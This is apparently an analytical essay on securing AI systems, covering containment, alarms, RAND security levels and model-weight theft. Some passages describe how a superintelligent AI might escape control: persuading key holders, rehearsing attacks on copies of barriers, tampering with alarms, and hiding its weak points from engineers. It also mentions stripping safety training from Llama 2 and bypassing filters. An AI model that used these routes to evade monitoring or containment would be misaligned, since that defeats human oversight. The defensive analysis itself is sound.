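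The example is unusually favorable to the defenders, because Alice and Bob only want to keep a message secret. A one-time pad can't keep a waterworks running or a pathogen in its freezer. It is also awkward to use, because the key must be as long as the message and has to reach Bob safely. But Alice and Bob don't need anything from AIvan, so they avoid the dilemma of usefulness that is so damaging to boxing. Hardening in general avoids it too, since the operators of a power grid, for example, lose nothing by shutting out a hostile AI.

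Hardening also protects against more AIs than boxing does. A box protects people only from the AI inside it, and a careless developer may not build one. Hardening a laboratory protects it against every AI, including one whose weights a thief has stolen and stripped of safety training.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater consider whether an AI might get around these protections by persuading someone to hand over the key. They argue that persuasion is uncertain, that a failed attempt may expose the AI, and that using a key can require several people to act together. A shared-secret scheme can enforce this requirement with geometry. Suppose the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person holds a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two people can draw the line and read off the secret. One person alone learns nothing about it, because lines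 through a single point can cross the axis at any height. If the scheme uses a parabola instead, three people are needed.

How much it helps to split access among several people depends on how persuasive the AI is. Suppose five people hold shares, any three can unlock the system, and the AI can approach all of them in secret. If it has a 10% chance of persuading each one independently, it persuades three or more about 0.9% of the time. At 50%, it succeeds half the time, so the scheme is no better than a single gatekeeper. At 70%, it succeeds 84% of the time, and the scheme is worse than a single gatekeeper because the AI can succeed even if two people refuse. A developer who expects a very persuasive AI should therefore require everyone's agreement and have each person report any approach.

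The gatekeepers also have to differ in what persuades them. *Some ideas on how to handle mildly superpersuasive AIs* explicitly assumes that an AI that has persuaded Alice can't enable her to persuade Bob. The post allows for an exception if the AI tells Alice something that she feels compelled to share with everyone. It also considers whether certain inputs could make human brains malfunction, much as tiny changes to a picture can fool an image classifier. If one such input worked on most people, it would get past five gatekeepers almost as easily as one.

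### How far the limits reach

Some of the limits are real beyond reasonable doubt. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* describes one, on forecasting. In a chaotic system, tiny errors grow until the prediction is useless, and quantum mechanics guarantees that some error is always present. If errors grow tenfold every day, measuring the system ten times more precisely extends the forecast by one day, and measuring it a million times more precisely extends it by only six. A superintelligence planning to take over would probably have to act without knowing how crowds, markets and governments would react.

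Software is different because engineers design computers to be predictable. An AI that wants to break into a bank can often obtain the operating system the bank uses, and no law of physics prevents it from rehearsing on its own copy until the attack works.

Limits on computation also apply to defenders. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no guardrail, a program that decides which programs an AI agent may run, can block every dangerous program and allow every safe one. This result is much like the theorem about harm checkers. The paper also proves that no finite blacklist can catch every dangerous program, because an attacker can add a useless instruction to a blacklisted program and get a new one that does the same damage.

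A more practical objection is that people have already beaten most of these safeguards. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant whose control systems had no internet connection, most likely after someone carried it in on a USB stick. A Faraday cage fails if someone inside it helps the attacker. Even a channel that carries only one bit per second can leak a 256-bit key in a little over four minutes. It seems rash to expect measures that ordinary spies can defeat to stop something far cleverer. Vermeer and Heitzenrater can fairly answer that these failures came from poor practice and not from any flaw in the physics. But a superintelligence would also look for poor practice, and it would probably find more of it than the spies did.

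An AI could use new science to get around the limits without breaking any of them. Medieval knights who hardened their castle against every siege engine they knew would have had no protection from a nuclear bomb, although the bomb obeys the same laws of physics as a catapult. The defenders in RAND's example can respond to new physics only because they know that AIvan wants the message. Outside the example, people don't know what an AI would attack or how.

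There is also a lot to defend. An AI might try to win by killing 1% of humanity and threatening the rest. To rule that out, people would have to secure nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, food and water supplies, nuclear power stations and every self-driving car that a hacker could turn into a weapon. Many of these have thousands of separate owners, few of whom worry about superintelligence. Security teams also have to retest each defence whenever the threat changes. This could take decades, so the plan makes most sense to people who expect a slow takeoff.

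These objections make it unlikely that limits alone would keep humanity safe from a superintelligence. They are much weaker against the claim that such limits would delay it and make it more likely to be discovered, which is all that RAND set out to defend.

### Leaving an AI less to steal

A related argument for hardening is that it helps even if some defences fail. An escaped AI needs resources, and every computer it can't steal leaves it a little weaker. It also can't earn much by trading if markets are efficient, and it will find it harder to get paid work if other AIs already do most of the jobs it can do. In the most extreme version of this strategy, defenders release their own AIs to break into vulnerable machines and secure them before a misaligned AI gets there.

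The benefit of securing each computer depends on how many the AI needs. Suppose that a million computers could each run a copy of an escaped AI, that 5% of them are easy to break into, and that its plan needs 10,000 copies. The AI can use 50,000 computers, and halving the share of easy targets still leaves it 25,000. The plan fails only if defenders get the share below 1%. If the AI can instead succeed with fewer copies but works more slowly, every improvement helps, and the first halving doubles the time it needs.

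The argument is much weaker for attacks that need only one success. An AI that wants a deadly virus may need to break into only one laboratory. If 99 out of a hundred are perfectly secure and the AI can find the other one, their security hasn't slowed it down much. Because attackers choose the weakest point, defenders must do a lot of work for each small gain in safety. It therefore makes sense to spread a security budget evenly across ordinary computers, but among laboratories that hold the worst pathogens, the money should go to whichever has the poorest defences.

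Self-interest won't close all these gaps. Rivalry gives states reason to harden their military networks, since they constantly spy on each other, but less reason to prepare for a plague that would kill everyone, since none of them wants to release one. Economic progress can also make a society easier to disrupt. A factory that keeps no spare parts saves money in normal times but stops within days if a cyberattack closes the port.

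### Layers and common causes

Defence in depth can look extremely strong on paper. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an AI has to get past four layers: a sandbox, a filter on network traffic, a second AI that watches for suspicious behaviour and a human who approves each action. Each layer fails against one attempt in ten, and the failures are independent. All four then fail together with a probability of

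0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

or once in 10,000 attempts.

Now add a 5% chance of a common-cause failure. Perhaps all four layers run on the same cloud service and a flaw there opens everything at once. The probability becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0501,

or about 5%. The common cause has made failure about 500 times likelier. A fifth layer with the same weakness would change the total by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, whereas halving the chance of the common cause would cut it nearly in half. A developer in this position should stop adding layers and ask what the existing ones share, whether that is a cloud provider, a single administrator's password or the same underlying language model.

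The result also depends heavily on the 10% failure rate. If each layer fails against 50% of attempts, four independent layers all fail 6% of the time. If each fails against 90%, all four fail 66% of the time. Nobody has measured these rates for a superintelligence, so the calculation can't show that four layers would contain one. It does show that adding independent layers improves security, but only slightly if the attacker can get through each one almost every time.

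### What alarms add

An AI may get more than one try. If its chance on each is one in 10,000, a thousand independent tries succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095,

or about 9.5%. Given enough tries, success is almost certain, and this is the sense in which no barrier lasts forever.

An alarm changes this completely. Suppose that each failed try has a 10% chance of being detected, after which the developers stop the AI for good. It will then get about ten tries on average. The chance that a success comes before detection is

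0.0001 ÷ (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.1) ≈ 0.001,

or about 0.1%, even if the AI would otherwise have gone on trying forever. The alarm doesn't have to be very good:

| Chance that a failed try leads to a permanent stop | Chance that the AI succeeds first |
|---|---|
| None | 100%, given unlimited tries |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 0.1% |

This is the best numerical argument for security against a very capable AI. A barrier that would certainly fail eventually can still be useful if it forces the AI to make attempts that people can see.

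A commenter on Dai's post proposed replacing the obvious routes out of a box with alarmed traps, such as fake network connections and pretend host machines. An AI that couldn't tell the traps from real openings would risk discovery whenever it tested one. The traps might delay a cautious AI even if it never set one off. The commenter also worried about terminal programs, the text windows through which researchers would probably read a boxed AI's output. Most were written in languages prone to memory errors, and few people had checked them for security.

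A superintelligence could undermine the calculation by rehearsing on a copy of the barrier, where nobody would see its failures, or by tampering with the alarm first. It might also succeed on its first attempt, in which case the alarm would not help. If there is a 5% chance that the barrier contains a fatal flaw that the AI will recognise at once, its overall chance of escape is a little over 5%, even if failed attempts are almost always detected.

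The table also assumes that people respond effectively. If they ignore nine alarms out of ten, a 10% chance of detection becomes a 1% chance of stopping the AI, and the AI is ten times as likely to succeed before anyone stops it. There are reasons to expect a poor response. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports that governments have no common framework for analysing loss of control incidents and responding to them, and that there is no clear consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to them.

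*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises in which participants responded to attacks by rogue AIs. The participants found existing capabilities inadequate. They wanted governments to prepare before a crisis by developing ways to analyse AI and cyber incidents quickly, making infrastructure more resilient and writing a detailed response plan. Opinions formed during a fictional crisis are weak evidence about a real one, but the advice makes sense, because an alarm at a power company is little use if nobody knows whom to call. Detection could also have a wider benefit if a failed escape served as a warning shot.

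### What delay is worth

Suppose that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20%, and that one more year of alignment research would reduce it to 15%. A barrier has a 30% chance of gaining that year. Its value is

0.30 × (20 − 15) = 1.5 percentage points.

That is a large benefit for a barrier that provides no delay 70% of the time and never holds permanently. The figures are invented, but they illustrate that the benefit depends on how likely the delay is, how long it lasts and how much anyone would do with it.

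A fast takeoff shrinks the second of these, perhaps to a week or less. If the benefit is proportional to the time gained, its value falls quickly:

| Delay | Fall in risk if the delay happens | Value at a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 5 points | 1.5 points |
| One month | 0.4 points | 0.13 points |
| One week | 0.1 points | 0.03 points |
| One day | 0.01 points | 0.004 points |

A week might be worth even less than the table suggests, because researchers can't design, run and check a major experiment in that time.

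*The Problem* argues that a fast takeoff is likely. It points to Go, where within a year AIs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. The example shows that human ability is not a natural stopping point for AI. It is weaker evidence about speed, because a Go program can practise by playing millions of games against itself, whereas an AI trying to cure a disease or build a weapon has to wait for physical experiments.

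Fast progress could also make a short delay more valuable. Suppose AIs do ten years' worth of alignment research in a year. A month's delay then allows ten months' worth of research, which by the same calculation is worth about 1.25 points, nearly as much as the original year. This works only if people can trust the AIs doing the research. If those AIs share the flaw that made the confined AI dangerous, the extra month may produce a lot of research that nobody should rely on.

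Other AIs could also help with defence. If the most capable AI can design a new pathogen, the second most capable may be able to design the sensors and air filters that stop it spreading. An AI six months behind the leader would still be a useful defender in a slow takeoff, but might be too weak to help in a fast one. Security measures that contained the leader for those six months would let the defender catch up. This requires a second AI that is both aligned and close behind the leader, and there might be none if a government merged its leading developers into a single project.

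Delay can also add risk, because a careful developer that keeps its best AI behind a barrier may lose ground to a careless one. Suppose this creates a 10% chance that the careless developer gets there first, which would raise the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 30%. The expected risk then rises by 1 percentage point, which cancels two-thirds of the original benefit. The increase would be smaller if every developer had to use similar barriers. Hardening mostly avoids this increase, because a better-defended power grid slows the careless developer's AI as much as anyone's.

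In a fast takeoff, alarms lose less of their value than delay does if the response to them is automatic. A switch that cuts the power when a trap goes off needs seconds rather than months. But it can only stop copies of the AI on machines it controls, so it has to work before the AI reaches other people's machines.

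## The view that protecting AI developers from thieves comes first

Spies and criminals already break into technology companies, while no developer has yet had to contain a superintelligence. Many people who work on AI security therefore worry first about human thieves. Some rank protection against theft above research on making AI safe, because a thief can undo most of what that research achieves.

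### How a theft could lead to catastrophe

Running a stolen copy of a frontier model costs far less than training one. RAND (2024) cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, and puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The weights take up a few terabytes, which would fit on a handful of ordinary disks.

A thief who copies a model escapes the developer's filters, monitoring and power to ban customers, because these all depend on the developer's servers. The copy keeps its safety training, but the thief can remove it. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish described how his research group spent a few hundred dollars to strip the safety training from Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published. Thieves could do the same to a much more capable model and then use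 it without being monitored.

A theft can also be dangerous even if the thief never misuses the model. Suppose a developer is twelve months ahead of a rival state and plans to spend six months of that lead on testing. The rival steals the weights and has them running a month later. If the developer still spends six months testing, it may finish five months behind, so it will be tempted to skip the tests. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety, but not a lead of one or two months, which would leave no margin. He was most worried about the theft of a model able to do AI research, because the thief could use it to build the next one.

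Aschenbrenner assumes that an American developer would use its lead to be careful. It might instead use the lead to release more products, in which case theft would reduce safety much less than he thinks.

Finally, governments can't enforce rules on a stolen copy of a model that nobody can locate. They can order a company to retrain its model or switch it off, but that wouldn't affect the stolen copy. Ladish adds that the people willing to steal a model are probably less careful than the people who built it. There are exceptions, such as an intelligence service, which would have its own reasons to keep a stolen model away from terrorists. But it would also have to guard its copy, which another thief could steal.

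RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral, and were too weak for either leak to cause a catastrophe. No later theft has been publicly confirmed, but this is only slightly reassuring, because Ladish thinks victims never detect most attacks by states.

### Why security might have to come before safety research

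In a 2022 post, Ladish and Lennart Heim urged AI developers to build secure systems early. The post followed up a 2019 call by Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser for people to take up security careers. Ladish and Heim expected states to target any organisation close to AGI, and thought that stopping the attacks would keep AGI from incautious groups and ease the competitive pressure on everyone else. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, went further in *Why Security Comes First*, written shortly before Donald Trump's second term. He called security even more urgent than safety and gave three arguments.

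One argument for putting security first is that secure chips, data centres and staff vetting take longer to arrange than the gap between one generation of models and the next. Safety research is mostly software work, so a reasonably safe AI could help make its successor safer. If dangerous models will arrive in four years, a secure data centre takes four years to build, and a safety project takes one year, then work on the data centre has to start today, while the safety project could wait three years.

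This is a good argument about what to start first. It is a weaker guide to what deserves the most money, because the data centre might need only a small design team in its first year. It also assumes the earlier AI is safe enough to trust with the research, which people who expect alignment to be very hard would dispute. Brundage himself dislikes leaving safety until later and thinks developers should work on security and safety at the same time.

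He also argues that nobody can govern a technology that doesn't stay in one place, or control one that outsiders are tampering with. Regulators need to know who has a model before they can ask whether its owner is using it safely. Most kinds of regulation therefore require security, but security is far from sufficient, because guarding a model achieves little if another company publishes the weights of an equally capable one.

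A rival doesn't always need the weights, either. In distillation, it asks a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of using this method to extract capabilities from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Guards and locked server rooms can't prevent distillation while a company sells access to its model, so the company has to spot suspicious accounts or limit what they can ask.

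Brundage's remaining argument is that a company may have too little financial reason to prevent thefts because much of the cost falls on others. Suppose a security measure costs a company $1 billion and cuts the chance of a theft from 40% to 20%. A theft would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $50 billion. On average, the measure saves the company $0.4 billion and everyone else $10 billion, but the company still loses $0.6 billion by adopting it. Brundage also points out that the company may never discover a theft, and that the public may never hear of one the company does discover. Gekker and colleagues add that the problem gets worse at higher levels of security, because each extra layer of protection costs much more than the one before.

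Companies also suffer only part of the harm from a badly aligned model, so this argument doesn't by itself put security ahead of safety research. Brundage thinks companies have weaker incentives to work on security than on safety, but admits that he doesn't do the comparison justice. Ladish expects companies to reach SL3 on RAND's scale out of self-interest, and perhaps some of them to reach SL4, but not SL5, which he guesses would take about a third of a company's budget. If he is right, a funder outside the companies should concentrate on the security work that companies wouldn't do out of self-interest.

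### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI developers and people from national security agencies, to work out what each level would require. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | One of its requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and professionals who attack at random | Staff need more than a password to log in |
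| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stay on servers and never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Authorised staff use the weights only through software that makes copying them difficult |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Outside production use, weights stay on a completely isolated network |

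The requirement at SL4 works because weights are such a large file. A one-terabyte file is 8 × 10¹² bits. If the hardware lets out a million bits a second, a thief who has defeated every other defence needs about three months to extract it. At ten thousand bits a second, extraction takes 25 years. But that rate allows only about 1,250 characters of uncompressed text a second, enough to answer a few customers at a time. A company serving millions of people would need a far higher limit. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

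They disagreed even more about the top of the scale. Some believed that the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the strongest states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes such an operation as comparable to a thousand experts working for years with up to $1 billion and tools years ahead of anything publicly known. Nobody outside the agencies that could mount such an operation can test a defence against it, so any claim to have reached SL5 would involve some guesswork.

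### Where developers stand

In early 2024, Ladish guessed that most developers were between SL2 and SL3. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with some possibly starting on SL4 and others far behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, put the leading companies at roughly SL3.

The most recent figures are no higher. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. The Financial Times cited two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report. In UDN's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*, a Taiwanese account of the same story, Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' defences, says that neither has fully reached SL3.

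These judgements are all informal, and the people making them may have relied on each other's. But the judgements agree that developers are well short of SL4. They also suggest that security at the best companies rose by less than one level in almost three years, while their models became much more valuable to steal.

A 2026 incident shows that SL3 can be hard to achieve. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that contractors at companies labelling data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an access key, then used it to run models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which was exposed for about two weeks without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning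 about it. But Anthropic learned about it from an outside tip, which supports Brundage's point that a company may not notice an intrusion on its own.

### What SL5 would still need

In 2024, RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was not yet possible. But its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) says that builders could use proven technology to construct SL5 facilities today, if those facilities only run trained models. The facilities would use data diodes, devices that physically let information through in one direction only. RAND recommends such facilities for national security and emergency response.

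Developing new models is harder to protect, because researchers constantly change the code and bring in large amounts of data. A March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues from the SL5 Task Force, an industry group, would put research on an air-gapped network and keep the weights in even more isolated enclaves, each in a single building. Any transfer too large for an enclave's outgoing connection would have to travel on encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train one model across distant sites.

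Today's chips are not ready for SL5, at which an AI chip should protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around it or has physical access to the chip itself. Nvidia's Blackwell chips partly rely on the computer's main processor for protection, and commercial chips generally aren't designed to resist physical attacks. New features take years to develop, so AI developers have to request them from chip makers well in advance. The draft also requires developers to screen all incoming data for hidden attacks, but no known method does this reliably against a sophisticated adversary.

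Private companies may also be unable to vet their own staff well enough. Gekker and colleagues argue that only a government has the powers SL5 requires, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it. But the usual government methods suit the industry badly. Thiergart notes that many of the best engineers are not American citizens, that security clearances take too long, and that strictly compartmentalizing information would make research prohibitively slow. Standards are also at an early stage. In July, NIST (2026) scheduled workshop talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3, which the leading companies may not have reached yet.

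Even perfect protection for weights would not protect the methods used to make them. A bandwidth limit that makes stealing a terabyte take 25 years would let a few lines of code out in under a second. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal such knowledge and notes that a brief conversation can be enough to reveal it. Aschenbrenner thought protecting these secrets was more urgent than protecting weights, and predicted in 2024 that China would obtain key breakthroughs within two years. That period is over, but successful espionage usually stays secret, so the public record can't show whether he was right.

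### Being ready to switch it on

Full SL5 would slow research badly, and today's models may not justify it. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, therefore proposes that developers aim to be able to switch on extreme security quickly, for example within three months. They would need to be able to do this before AIs can massively speed up AI research, which he thinks could plausibly happen as early as 2027. He suggests that an acceptable plan might, for example, cost $10 billion to set up and $10 billion a year to run, and slow research by 75%. A plan that stopped research altogether wouldn't count, because no developer would use it.

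Developers following this advice would start with the slow physical work, such as building data centres they could later isolate. The SL5 Task Force similarly wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

Delaying the switch to stronger security saves a lot of money if the dangerous models arrive late, but the developer has to recognise when to start. If the switch takes six months and the developer starts it three months before its model becomes worth a major operation to steal, thieves have a three-month opening. The developer also has a reason to keep putting off the decision, because switching would slow its work immediately. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* recommends SL3 for current models and says that even a safety-focused company should not adopt SL5 alone, partly because less careful rivals would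 then rush ahead of it. An agreement that made several developers switch at the same time would remove most of that problem.

### Whether good security would speed up the race

The forum post *Hot Take* argues that better security could make things worse. Companies would invest little in training models that anyone could steal, because they couldn't profit much from them. But if nobody could steal a model, the first company or country to build AGI could dominate everyone else, so companies and countries would race to be first.

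The effect could be large. Suppose that winning the race is worth $100 billion to a company that keeps its model to itself, but only $10 billion if a thief copies it. With an 80% chance of theft, the prize is worth $28 billion on average. Security that cuts the chance of theft to 20% raises that average to $82 billion. The company would then be willing to spend nearly three times as much for the same improvement in its chance of winning.

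Security can also have the opposite effect, because it lets the leader slow down without a thief catching up. Suppose, as before, that a theft would cut a twelve-month lead to one month. Reducing the chance of theft from 80% to 20% then saves 0.6 × 11 = 6.6 months of lead on average. If the leader would use half of that for caution, security adds 3.3 months of careful work. Assuming a month of careful work is as useful as a month's delay in dangerous AI, security does net harm only if the bigger prize brings dangerous AI forward by more than 3.3 months. If the leader would use none of its lead for caution, there is no gain to offset the acceleration.

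The prize grows this much only if fear of theft is holding back investment, but the post notes that OpenAI had just raised $40 billion despite its weak security. Perhaps investors don't expect a theft, or perhaps they expect to earn their money from customers who would never buy from a thief. Either way, better security would add much less to the prize than in the example. The companies' behaviour also suggests this. If SL5 nearly tripled the value of winning, they would be hurrying to reach it, and Brundage complains that they are not.

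The objection is stronger for governments, which may care more about a decisive military advantage than about sales. A state that knew its rivals could not copy its AGI would have more reason to rush, and its rivals, unable to steal it, might start crash programmes of their own. Strong secrecy might also make a leader hurry because it could no longer see that its rivals were far behind. But Thiergart argues that two states at about the same stage of AI development would be strongly tempted to sabotage each other's models, and good security would make that harder.

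The answer depends largely on how much investment is being held back by poor security, how soon rivals would catch up without stealing, and whether leaders would use extra time for caution. There is some evidence on investment, and it supports the case for security, but there is much less on how leaders would behave. The post deliberately leaves out misuse, but grants that the case for security is much stronger for anyone who worries mainly about misuse, since a terrorist with a stolen model is dangerous whoever wins the race.

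### Why the case does not need a box that holds

Thiergart helps to lead the SL5 Task Force, though she is certain that nobody can contain a superintelligence indefinitely. As with MIRI's proposed halt, the two are consistent because the main adversaries are people, whose skill and budgets are limited. She hopes that strong containment would also buy time against a misaligned AI, but the draft standard contains no measures designed specifically for that.

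Preventing theft could even reduce the risk from a superintelligence that no barrier could hold. Suppose that anyone who develops a certain model further has a 10% chance of losing control of the result. If one developer has the model, the risk is 10%. If four thieves copy it and the five chances are independent, the risk that at least one loses control is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41,

or about 41%. The true figure would be lower if all five lost control for the same reason, such as a flaw in the original model, and higher if the thieves were less careful. Security lowers the risk here by keeping the number of developers down, and it has to work only against people, before any superintelligence exists.

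A fast takeoff would shorten the period in which a nearly superintelligent model could be stolen, but it would also make a theft then much more harmful. The argument for putting security first fails only for someone who thinks that even the most careful developer would certainly lose control, because one developer would then be as dangerous as five. Even that person would want the weights protected if they hoped for a halt to AI development.

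## The view that extra effort is better spent elsewhere

Someone can agree that AI developers should protect their model weights and still think extra money would do more good in another field. Some people regard security as a last resort if alignment fails. Others say that banks and governments already pay for plenty of security work, that AI will soon make it cheap, or that strict security gets in the way of safety research. These arguments are independent of one another.

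### Security as the last approach

In 2019 Ben Pace, who helps to run the forum LessWrong, argued that making AIs more useful doesn't make them more secure. Unlike a badly built bridge, a badly built AI might look for its own weak points, hide them from the engineers and exploit them later. He compared tools for understanding AIs to watching prisoners who do jobs around a prison. If the guards can see into only one office block, prisoners will work honestly there and dig any tunnels in the next block. Pace thought that as AIs became vastly more capable, the main job would be securing them against their own hostile reasoning, and that tools revealing only part of that reasoning might help very little.

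Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, agreed that anyone facing a powerful adversary needs security, but he questioned why anyone would build such an adversary. He argued that developers should first try to make an AI that tries to do what people want and, if they can't, should limit its power or not build it at all. Their last resort should be to build a hostile AI far more capable than themselves and then work out how to secure it.

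Shah still wanted some security in the plan. A detector that warns of hostile behaviour has to be very reliable, because a flaw it misses could grow into an adversary. But Shah expected flaws to arise by chance, which makes them much easier to catch. A detector that misses one flaw in a thousand catches 99.9% of those that arise at random, but it may catch none if an AI is deliberately searching for a flaw it misses.

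Shah said that his view assumed a gradual takeoff and would change radically if he came to expect a sudden jump. Yudkowsky expects fast progress but agrees with him about the order of priorities. He has written that the first line of defence should be an AI that doesn't want to hurt anyone, and that a concrete bunker around it may or may not be a cost-effective backup. The two differ mainly over how easily developers could build a hostile AI by accident.

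An order of preference doesn't settle how to spend money, though. Suppose that alignment has a 20% chance of failing, and that failure means catastrophe unless security prevents it. Suppose also that spending $10 million on alignment research would cut the chance of failure to 19.9%, while spending it on security would prevent catastrophe in 1% of the cases where alignment failed. The alignment research would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points and the security work by 0.2, so security would be the better use of the money even though it comes last in the order of preference. Shah's argument is strongest if security would hardly ever help once alignment had failed, which is plausible for a superintelligence that people want to use. It doesn't apply to human thieves, who would steal a well-aligned model as readily as a misaligned one.

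### Whether the field is already crowded

The research company Gartner forecast in September that the world will spend $247.5 billion on information security in 2026, according to Software Strategies Blog. A year earlier, Gartner's Upadhyay, Canales and colleagues (2025) had predicted $244 billion in *Forecast*. IT-Online's *Global security spend to top $300bn in 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure of $308 billion from IDC, another research company.

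Philanthropists spend far less on AI safety. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what 13 funders expect to give in 2026, and the entries add up to about $1.85 billion. The total is rough because some money appears twice and many entries are guesses, and it leaves out what AI developers spend on their own safety research. If the total is accurate, the world spends about 130 times as much on security as these funders expect to give to AI safety. If the two problems were similar in scale, 80,000 Hours' rule of thumb would then imply that an extra dollar achieves about 130 times as much in AI safety as in security.

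AI safety is much less neglected than it used to be. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* put spending on reducing the worst risks from AI at around $50 million in 2020, and the field has grown almost fortyfold since then. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder on Manifund's list, recently approved $160 million for a single alignment organisation.

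Whether security is already too crowded for extra effort to do much about AI risk depends on what the current spending buys. The biggest buyers are banks, central governments and capital markets, and IT-Online reports that over half of spending on security software goes on managing access, protecting devices and analysing security data. Some of this also helps protect systems against an escaped AI. Buyers are preparing for future threats too. Nobody is known to have built a quantum computer that can break today's ciphers, but Gartner has raised its forecast for growth in firewall sales in 2027 from 7.8% to 13.4% because, according to Software Strategies Blog, many installed firewalls can't run post-quantum ciphers.

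But a bank buys security to limit its own losses. It has no reason to pay for a sandbox that could hold an advanced AI, or for a chip that protects model weights from physical tampering. Even the market for AI security mostly serves other purposes. Gartner (2026) puts that market at $2.8 billion in 2026, about 1% of all security spending, including $508 million for securing applications and $433 million for controlling how AI is used. A product that stops a clerk from pasting customers' records into a chatbot won't stop a state's hackers from stealing the chatbot's weights. Gartner lists almost half of the $2.8 billion under "other", which may include some more relevant work.

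Crowding is therefore a strong argument against funding more security in general, but not against funding specific work that the market neglects. Spending on computer security as a whole is 130 times spending on AI safety, while spending on AI security alone is only about 1.5 times as much. The part of AI security that could prevent a catastrophe must receive less still, though AI developers also spend undisclosed sums on protecting themselves.

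Computer security and AI safety may both be limited more by a lack of people than by a lack of money. IT-Online mentions a persistent shortage of security staff, and Coefficient Giving says there are more promising AI safety projects than people to work on them. Security has an advantage because its workforce is so large. A grant that moves an engineer from a bank to an AI developer removes very little protection against catastrophe, whereas one that moves an alignment researcher between laboratories may achieve nothing.

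### Whether AI will soon make security cheap

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argued in 2024 that people who worry about stolen weights overlook that the developer will have powerful AIs of its own by the time a theft could be catastrophic. Redwood's *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* describes how those AIs could carry out precautions that are too laborious for people.

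One precaution is to check every command that employees type. Suppose 1,000 employees each type 200 commands a day. A person who spent thirty seconds on each command could review 960 in an eight-hour day, so the company would need more than 200 reviewers. An AI that cost one cent per command could check them all for $2,000 a day, blocking the most suspicious ones and alerting a human.

The company could also take dangerous powers away from its staff. An engineer would describe a task in plain English and an AI would write the command, which would make it harder for a disloyal engineer to slip in a command with a hidden effect. AIs could investigate far more suspicious events than a human team has time for, and they could write detailed permissions that let each program reach only what it needs. SELinux, a free set of security tools, already supports such permissions, but Shlegeris says almost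 nobody outside the military uses it because it is annoying to configure.

Shlegeris was very unsure how much this would reduce the overall risk. He considered only threats from insiders, though he noted that most outside attackers begin by impersonating an insider. He also assumed the AIs doing the checking were not trying to undermine it. The checks might work even if a determined attacker could eventually fool them, because a company can fire a spy after the first failed attempt.

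Several people who replied to Shlegeris's post thought he had made using AI for security sound too easy. Many organisations don't log their computers' requests for internet addresses because there are so many of them, so an AI would have no record of them to examine. Good permissions also require people to change how they work, and employees of a fast-moving AI company may threaten to join a competitor if security slows them down. Another commenter warned that attackers would target the AI guards. An intruder who controlled one could destroy the evidence of a break-in, or forge an email that got a suspicious colleague fired.

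Events since then have only partly supported Shlegeris's prediction. Hugging Face used AI to detect and analyse the July 2026 break-in, which is the kind of investigation he had in mind. But informal estimates still put the leading developers at about SL3, even though their AIs have improved enormously since 2024. The AIs may not be good enough yet, or the developers may not have tried very hard. Shlegeris's prediction applied only if they treated security as a priority.

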